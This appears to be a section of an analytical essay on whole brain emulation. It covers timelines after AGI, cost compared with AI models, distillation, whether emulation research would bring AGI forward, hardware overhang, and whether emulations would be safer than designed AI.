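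A narrow tool could be an exception. Programs can now predict the shapes of proteins without being able to do a biologist's job, and a similar program might predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. Schons considers this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. It would remove one of the biggest obstacles, since nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. But researchers would first need a large training set of neurons recorded in a living animal and then scanned.

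### The first year after AGI

If AGI comes first, it could help people build emulations, but the memo argues that the first human emulation would still take about a year or more. AI could do the tracing and design the experiments, but some physical steps can't start until earlier ones finish.

| Step | Estimated time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and learn | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
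| Emulate a mouse and check it | 2 to 4 months | A mistake means changing the method and scanning again |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic minimum and says the work could easily take more than twelve. Finishing the human scan in a few months would require roughly $10 billion of equipment.

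Two to four months for the mouse emulation looks too short to catch faults that emerge slowly in its learning rules, because engineers would have to compare the emulation with living mice, which learn at normal speed. A cautious team might want to emulate a monkey as well before cutting up a human brain.

The first step could also be quicker than the memo predicts. Instead of growing neurons, an advanced AI might simulate the molecules inside a synapse to work out the learning rules. The memo estimates that such simulations currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as laboratory experiments, but better algorithms could reduce that. Simulations could not replace the scan, though. According to the memo, even a far more intelligent machine probably could not read a particular person's memories without something like today's slicing and imaging.

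### Emulations and AI as workers

If emulations and artificial general intelligence both exist, they will compete for the same chips. The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies.

In the memo's example, an AI model writes a 2,000-word document using about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that make up its output), which cost between 3 and 9 cents. An emulated person who took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. The comparison is unfair to the emulation if she writes a better document, or if the AI has to produce thousands of tokens of reasoning first. But even with a thousand times as many tokens, the AI would cost less than $100.

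Forecasters expect the first emulation to cost less than the memo's $40,000 an hour, but much more than a human specialist. In June 2026, the 41 forecasters on the Metaculus question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* gave a middle estimate of about $5,300 per subjective hour, with a range from $90 to $236,000. The middle estimate is about 26 times the pay of a $200-an-hour specialist.

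Emulations would also be hard to improve, because they would have to keep the learning methods that evolution found and the parts of the brain that a task doesn't need. The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI at purely intellectual work. That is a strong claim about machines nobody has built, but once AGI exists, emulations would not be the only machines able to do a researcher's job.

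Emulations would be left with work that needs a particular person. If a chemist has spent 30 years on a family of catalysts and never wrote down much of what she suspects about them, an emulation of her might carry on her research in a way that no AI trained on her papers could. Someone might also ask the emulation what she meant in an old notebook. But there are far too few of these jobs to support the large populations of copied workers in Hanson's scenario.

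Emulations might do more for science as objects of study. Schons compares them to laboratory instruments and suggests researchers could try some experiments on them before using living subjects, for example in mental health research. A scientist could silence one group of neurons in a model, restore the backup and silence a different group, which nobody can do with a living brain. Cheap AI would not remove the need for such experiments, since their aim is to learn about human brains. But they would mainly speed up neuroscience and medicine, whereas the original argument was about science in general.

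### Cheaper, compressed emulations

Engineers might be able to run emulations with much less computing power by training smaller neural networks to imitate the full model, a method AI developers call distillation. They would run the full emulation, record the spikes that enter and leave one brain region, and train a small network to produce the same output from the same input. The network could then replace that region, and they could repeat the process for the other regions.

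Nobody knows how much computing this would save. Carlsmith's much lower estimate for matching a brain's abilities suggests that savings are possible but doesn't guarantee them. Even a 200-fold reduction would only bring an emulation's cost down to the specialist's pay, which is still far more than AI costs for the same kind of work.

According to the memo, much depends on whether the brain divides neatly into regions. If it does, recorded spikes provide a huge amount of training data, whereas training the network only on what the emulated person says and does yields far less information from each expensive hour. The memo suggests that distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but expresses much less confidence about capturing how her beliefs and skills would change over months or years. Recording a single subjective year at $40,000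 an hour would cost about $350 million, and that year might cover very few of the situations in which she could learn something.

A compressed model might also be only a simulation, and make mistakes on research problems unlike its training data. Producing that data could mean putting an emulated person through years of experience just to record it, which the memo describes as a serious moral concern.

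## What emulation research could do to the timing and safety of AI

Most forecasts put AGI well before the first emulated person, but emulation research could still affect when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is.

### Two ways to bring AGI forward

Emulation research could help AI developers long before it produced an emulation. To emulate a chemist, researchers would need to know the brain's learning rules, and a team that worked out those rules in mice would probably publish them. AI developers could then try the rules in an artificial network. They wouldn't need a human connectome, and the network would only have to learn well, not behave like a particular mouse or person. The result would be brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI in older writing.

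A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on, which makes the brain an attractive source of ideas for AI. If the brain's learning rules explain this, AI companies would want them. But the explanation might instead be inborn wiring, or the fact that children can see and touch what people are talking about. Public funders already bring neuroscience and AI together. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) describes a meeting on brain-inspired computing and virtual brains, though the hopes expressed there were for neuroscience and brain health.

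Emulated people could also work on AI, though a hundred of them would occupy two million chips that AI researchers could otherwise use for experiments. Their speed might help more than their numbers. Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that AI research depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. Emulated researchers could make AGI arrive sooner only if they existed before it, while knowledge of the brain could do so at any time.

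### The 2011 workshop

In 2011 the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a two-day workshop, which Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote up in a report. The participants gave an 85 per cent chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before whole brain emulation. They leaned narrowly towards the view that speeding up emulation would increase the risk from AI.

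These numbers were personal judgements. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, quotes a passage that describes the exercise as an "expert elicitation" with "many shortcomings" in its design, and the conclusion as the group's best guess so far. People who already worried about AI organised the workshop, so its results can't replace a survey of neuroscientists.

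Most participants in another workshop two years earlier had been more favourable. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports that the vast majority said in an informal poll that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The two results are compatible, because emulations could be safer than designed AI even if attempts to build them usually produce something else.

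The 2011 group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if AI designed from scratch came first. Suppose that pushing emulation research leads to brain-inspired AI 85 per cent of the time and to emulation 15 per cent of the time. If brain-inspired AI had a 10 per cent chance of turning out well, emulation would need a 37 per cent chance for the push to break even. If brain-inspired AI had only a 5 per cent chance, emulation would need 65 per cent. (The 10 and 5 per cent are invented for illustration.)

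Timing was the deciding factor for the group. Participants thought emulation research would, if anything, make superhuman AI arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. A reader asked whether this reasoning also counted against speeding up ordinary AI research, and Muehlhauser agreed that it did.

Another reader doubted that brain-inspired AI would come first, because understanding neurons might bring engineers no closer to an intelligent machine than understanding transistors does. Someone replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is an example of how to arrange them, and that engineers could copy its simpler parts before the whole. The reply is reasonable, but most progress in AI since 2011 has depended little on new discoveries about the brain.

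### An estimate of one day

The 2026 memo discussed in earlier sections reaches a much less worrying conclusion. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's contribution to AI progress by the share of relevant neuroscience that the money would pay for:

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The 7 per cent is $100 million divided by the $1 billion to $2 billion that the memo assumes the world spends each year on neuroscience relevant to computation. The date of AGI cancels out. If AGI is twice as far away, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but the $100 million is half as large a share of what the world spends on it in that time. (A table in the memo labels the answer "per year of AI timeline", which would make it grow with the wait. By the memo's own reasoning, 0.8 days is the whole effect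 of a single $100 million.)

For the 3 per cent figure, the memo lists 20 major advances in AI. It rates neuroscience as a strong influence on only two, the idea of a neural network and a type of network used to recognise images. The more recent of these dates from 1989. Another five have a weak connection to neuroscience. The other 13 have no meaningful connection, and they include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo puts neuroscience's share at 20 per cent over the whole history of AI and close to nothing in the last five years.

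Counting advances this way gives the idea of a neural network the same weight as a small improvement in training, although nearly everything else on the list depends on neural networks. Past transfer from neuroscience to AI may also be a poor guide to how much emulation research would help, because neuroscientists have never had the complete wiring and activity of a mammal's brain, which an emulation project would try to get.

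The memo therefore uses an alternative assumption, a 20 per cent chance per decade that a neuroscience discovery speeds up AI by five years. The average speedup is then one year per decade, which raises the 3 per cent figure to 10 per cent.

| Assumption | Average effect of $100 million |
|---|---|
| The memo's central figures | 0.8 days |
| Relevant neuroscience costs $3 billion a year | 0.4 days |
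| Relevant neuroscience costs $0.5 billion a year | 2.2 days |
| 20% chance per decade of a five-year discovery | 2.6 days |
| The same, with emulation research ten times as likely per dollar to make it | 26 days |

The averages in the last two rows are misleading. An average of 2.6 days here means about a 1 in 700 chance of losing five years and otherwise no effect. The last row implies a 1 in 70 chance, and someone who thinks those five years would decide whether AGI is safe might reasonably refuse that risk.

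The one-day estimate is for a large donation, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a programme big enough to succeed. Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $20 billion would bring AGI forward by about five months on the memo's central figures, or 17 months if the chance of a large discovery is included. Both figures are probably too high, because later spending would tend to yield less and money spent after AGI arrives can't affect its date.

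### The case that the research does net harm

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, but expects the benefits to come only at the end. To emulate a person, researchers must solve many separate problems, from the behaviour of each cell type to changes in gene activity over hours. They will solve the easier ones first and may be stuck on the rest for years. By that point they will have published accurate models of parts of the brain, and AI companies have more people and money to turn such ideas into products. The author thinks solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad.

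The essay cites Flourish as evidence of demand. The company has $500 million in funding, according to the essay, and one neuroscientist there has spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". The author also compares emulation with AI safety research, some of which the author thinks made AI more capable without making it safe.

Defenders of emulation research have several answers, and the essay replies to many of them:

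- *Researchers can fill the gaps with machine learning and finish sooner.* The author replies that this would make the emulation less human. It might act like the original for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules took over.
- *Builders can copy a brain without understanding it.* Even if they could, the tools for copying a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex. And in practice, the author thinks, builders would have to study the pieces to find out whether their methods worked.
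- *The project can leave out the learning rules.* It would then reveal less, but a person who can think for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model, and those already exist.
- *A single project can keep its results secret until it succeeds.* The author doubts that such a large project could prevent leaks for so long.

It may be best to judge each kind of emulation research separately. A map of which neurons connect reveals little about how synapses change during learning, and the essay cites a 2023 argument by Byrnes that mapping is good from the standpoint of AI risk. The essay's author accepts this "a little bit". On this view, better microscopes and tracing software would be fairly safe to fund. Experiments on learning rules would be dangerous, but an emulated chemist couldn't do research for long without those rules.

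The essay's argument also depends on the brain using methods that AI developers still need. If designed AI reaches AGI within ten years, researchers will probably learn few of those methods in time to matter. The research is most risky if AI progress stalls, because developers would then be looking for new ideas. It would also be most useful then, because emulation would have its best chance of arriving first.

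### If the computers are ready first

The date of the first emulation matters less to society than how many others follow it in the next few months. Shulman and Sandberg examine this problem for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), and Sandberg writes in a summary that their argument also applies to emulations.

If computing power is the last thing missing, the first emulation will appear as soon as some project can barely afford to run it. There will be no spare computers for a second, and the number of emulations can grow only as fast as computers get cheaper. If computers are already good enough but nobody has worked out the learning rules, computers will keep improving in the meantime. When someone finds the rules, there will be enough hardware to run many copies immediately. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Hanson argued in 2009 that limited computing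 power would make the first emulations slow and give people more time to adapt.

The size of the overhang depends on which part of the hardware limits an emulation. The table starts in the year when a fixed budget is first enough to run one emulation, and it uses the hardware trends that Zanichelli and colleagues report.

| Further wait for the neuroscience | Emulations on the same budget, if memory bandwidth is the limit | If processing speed is the limit |
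|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 240 |
| 20 years | 110 | 59,000 |

Storing and moving synapse data is a harder problem than processing speed, so the middle column is more realistic. The jump would be far smaller than we would forecast from processing speed alone.

The richest owners already have some overhang. Although nobody yet knows how to make an emulation, 1 per cent of the chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run between 23 and 50 of them. If one byte per synapse were enough, the same chips could run more than 400. But if an emulation had to include the cell's chemistry, computing power could easily be the last obstacle.

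If emulations arrived suddenly, there would probably be many of them, but they would not run much faster than humans, because even five times human speed looks difficult on present hardware. They would also be copies of very few people, because scanning each person would take thousands of microscopes about a year.

In 2010, Sandberg therefore suggested that if AI seems to be held back by a missing insight, people could avoid a sudden jump later by working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that emulation arrives while computing power is still the limiting factor. Emulations might also supply the missing insight, which he thought would be relatively good because AI would then arrive while hardware was scarce. The 2011 workshop treated this possible spillover into AI as a reason not to hurry emulation research.

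His argument was stronger in 2010 than it is now. AI companies have since bought millions of chips, so developers would already have a great deal of hardware on which to use an insight from the brain. Speeding up emulation can no longer prevent that hardware overhang, though it could still keep it from growing.

### Whether emulations would be safer than designed AI

Interest in emulation as a safety measure has revived as people have come to expect AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as software intelligence that is aligned with people because it comes directly from human brains. It also notes that earlier discussions had reached no consensus on the worry that the neuroscience might advance AGI without helping safety. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) considered whether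 researchers could speed up emulation enough to reduce the danger from AGI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives arguments on both sides. People understand human abilities and weaknesses better than those of a new kind of machine. An emulation could inherit human motives without anyone having to write them down, and it couldn't quickly grow larger than a human brain. Emulations might also help people control later AI, because minds running at digital speed would be less far behind it.

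But an emulation might inherit a person's worst motives, or behave strangely in surroundings no human has lived in. Small errors in the model could also change the emulated person. According to the memo, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, while antidepressants alter how they process emotion and benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories. Slightly wrong learning rules might therefore change the emulated person's personality gradually, as if they had taken a drug for years.

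The memo also questions whether people are more trustworthy than AI. Developers test language models heavily and can study their internal states, whereas nobody can test in advance how a person would react to having a hundred copies. Engineers could record every spike in an emulation, but they would need to know far more neuroscience to read the emulated person's intentions from the recording.

Making an emulation more intelligent would add another danger. Bostrom notes that an emulation's changes as it improved itself might be harder to predict than those of a carefully designed AI. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls creating a superintelligence from an emulated brain "so obviously a bad idea". His objection is much weaker against an emulated chemist who runs at about human speed and has no access to her own code.

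Even safe emulations might only postpone the risk from AI, because people or emulations would probably still build designed AI later. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the change to a world with emulations carries its own 10 per cent risk. Developing emulations first would then lower the total risk only if it cut the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent.

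Supporters reply that emulated safety researchers could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem before anyone built AI. In the discussion of the 2011 report, one participant objected that emulated AI developers would get the same extra time. Another answered that whoever controlled the emulations would already be too powerful to have much reason to rush. Current hardware makes thousands of years doubtful, because at five times human speed, each researcher would get 50 subjective years in ten years of clock time, and AI developers would still need to wait those ten years.

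### Rivalry and war

A group with a long lead in emulation might feel able to work slowly and carefully on AI. A short lead could have the opposite effect, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to strike first or skip safety tests.

Eckersley and Sandberg describe several ways emulation could lead to conflict. If emulations thought much faster than people, human leaders might not have time to negotiate with them. People who lost their wages to copied workers might turn violent. Groups of emulations might distrust one another and mistake defensive preparations for an attack. Hardware limits make the speed problem less likely for early emulations, but they don't reduce the other risks. Only governments and very large companies could afford tens of thousands of chips per worker, so the organisations most likely to compete over the technology would be the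 first to have it. Their rivalry would be worse if emulations were easy to steal.

Shulman warns that a group of copies who will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim could override the values of everyone outside the group. But he also thinks its members could trust one another to keep agreements, which might make it easier to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, including a race to build AI.
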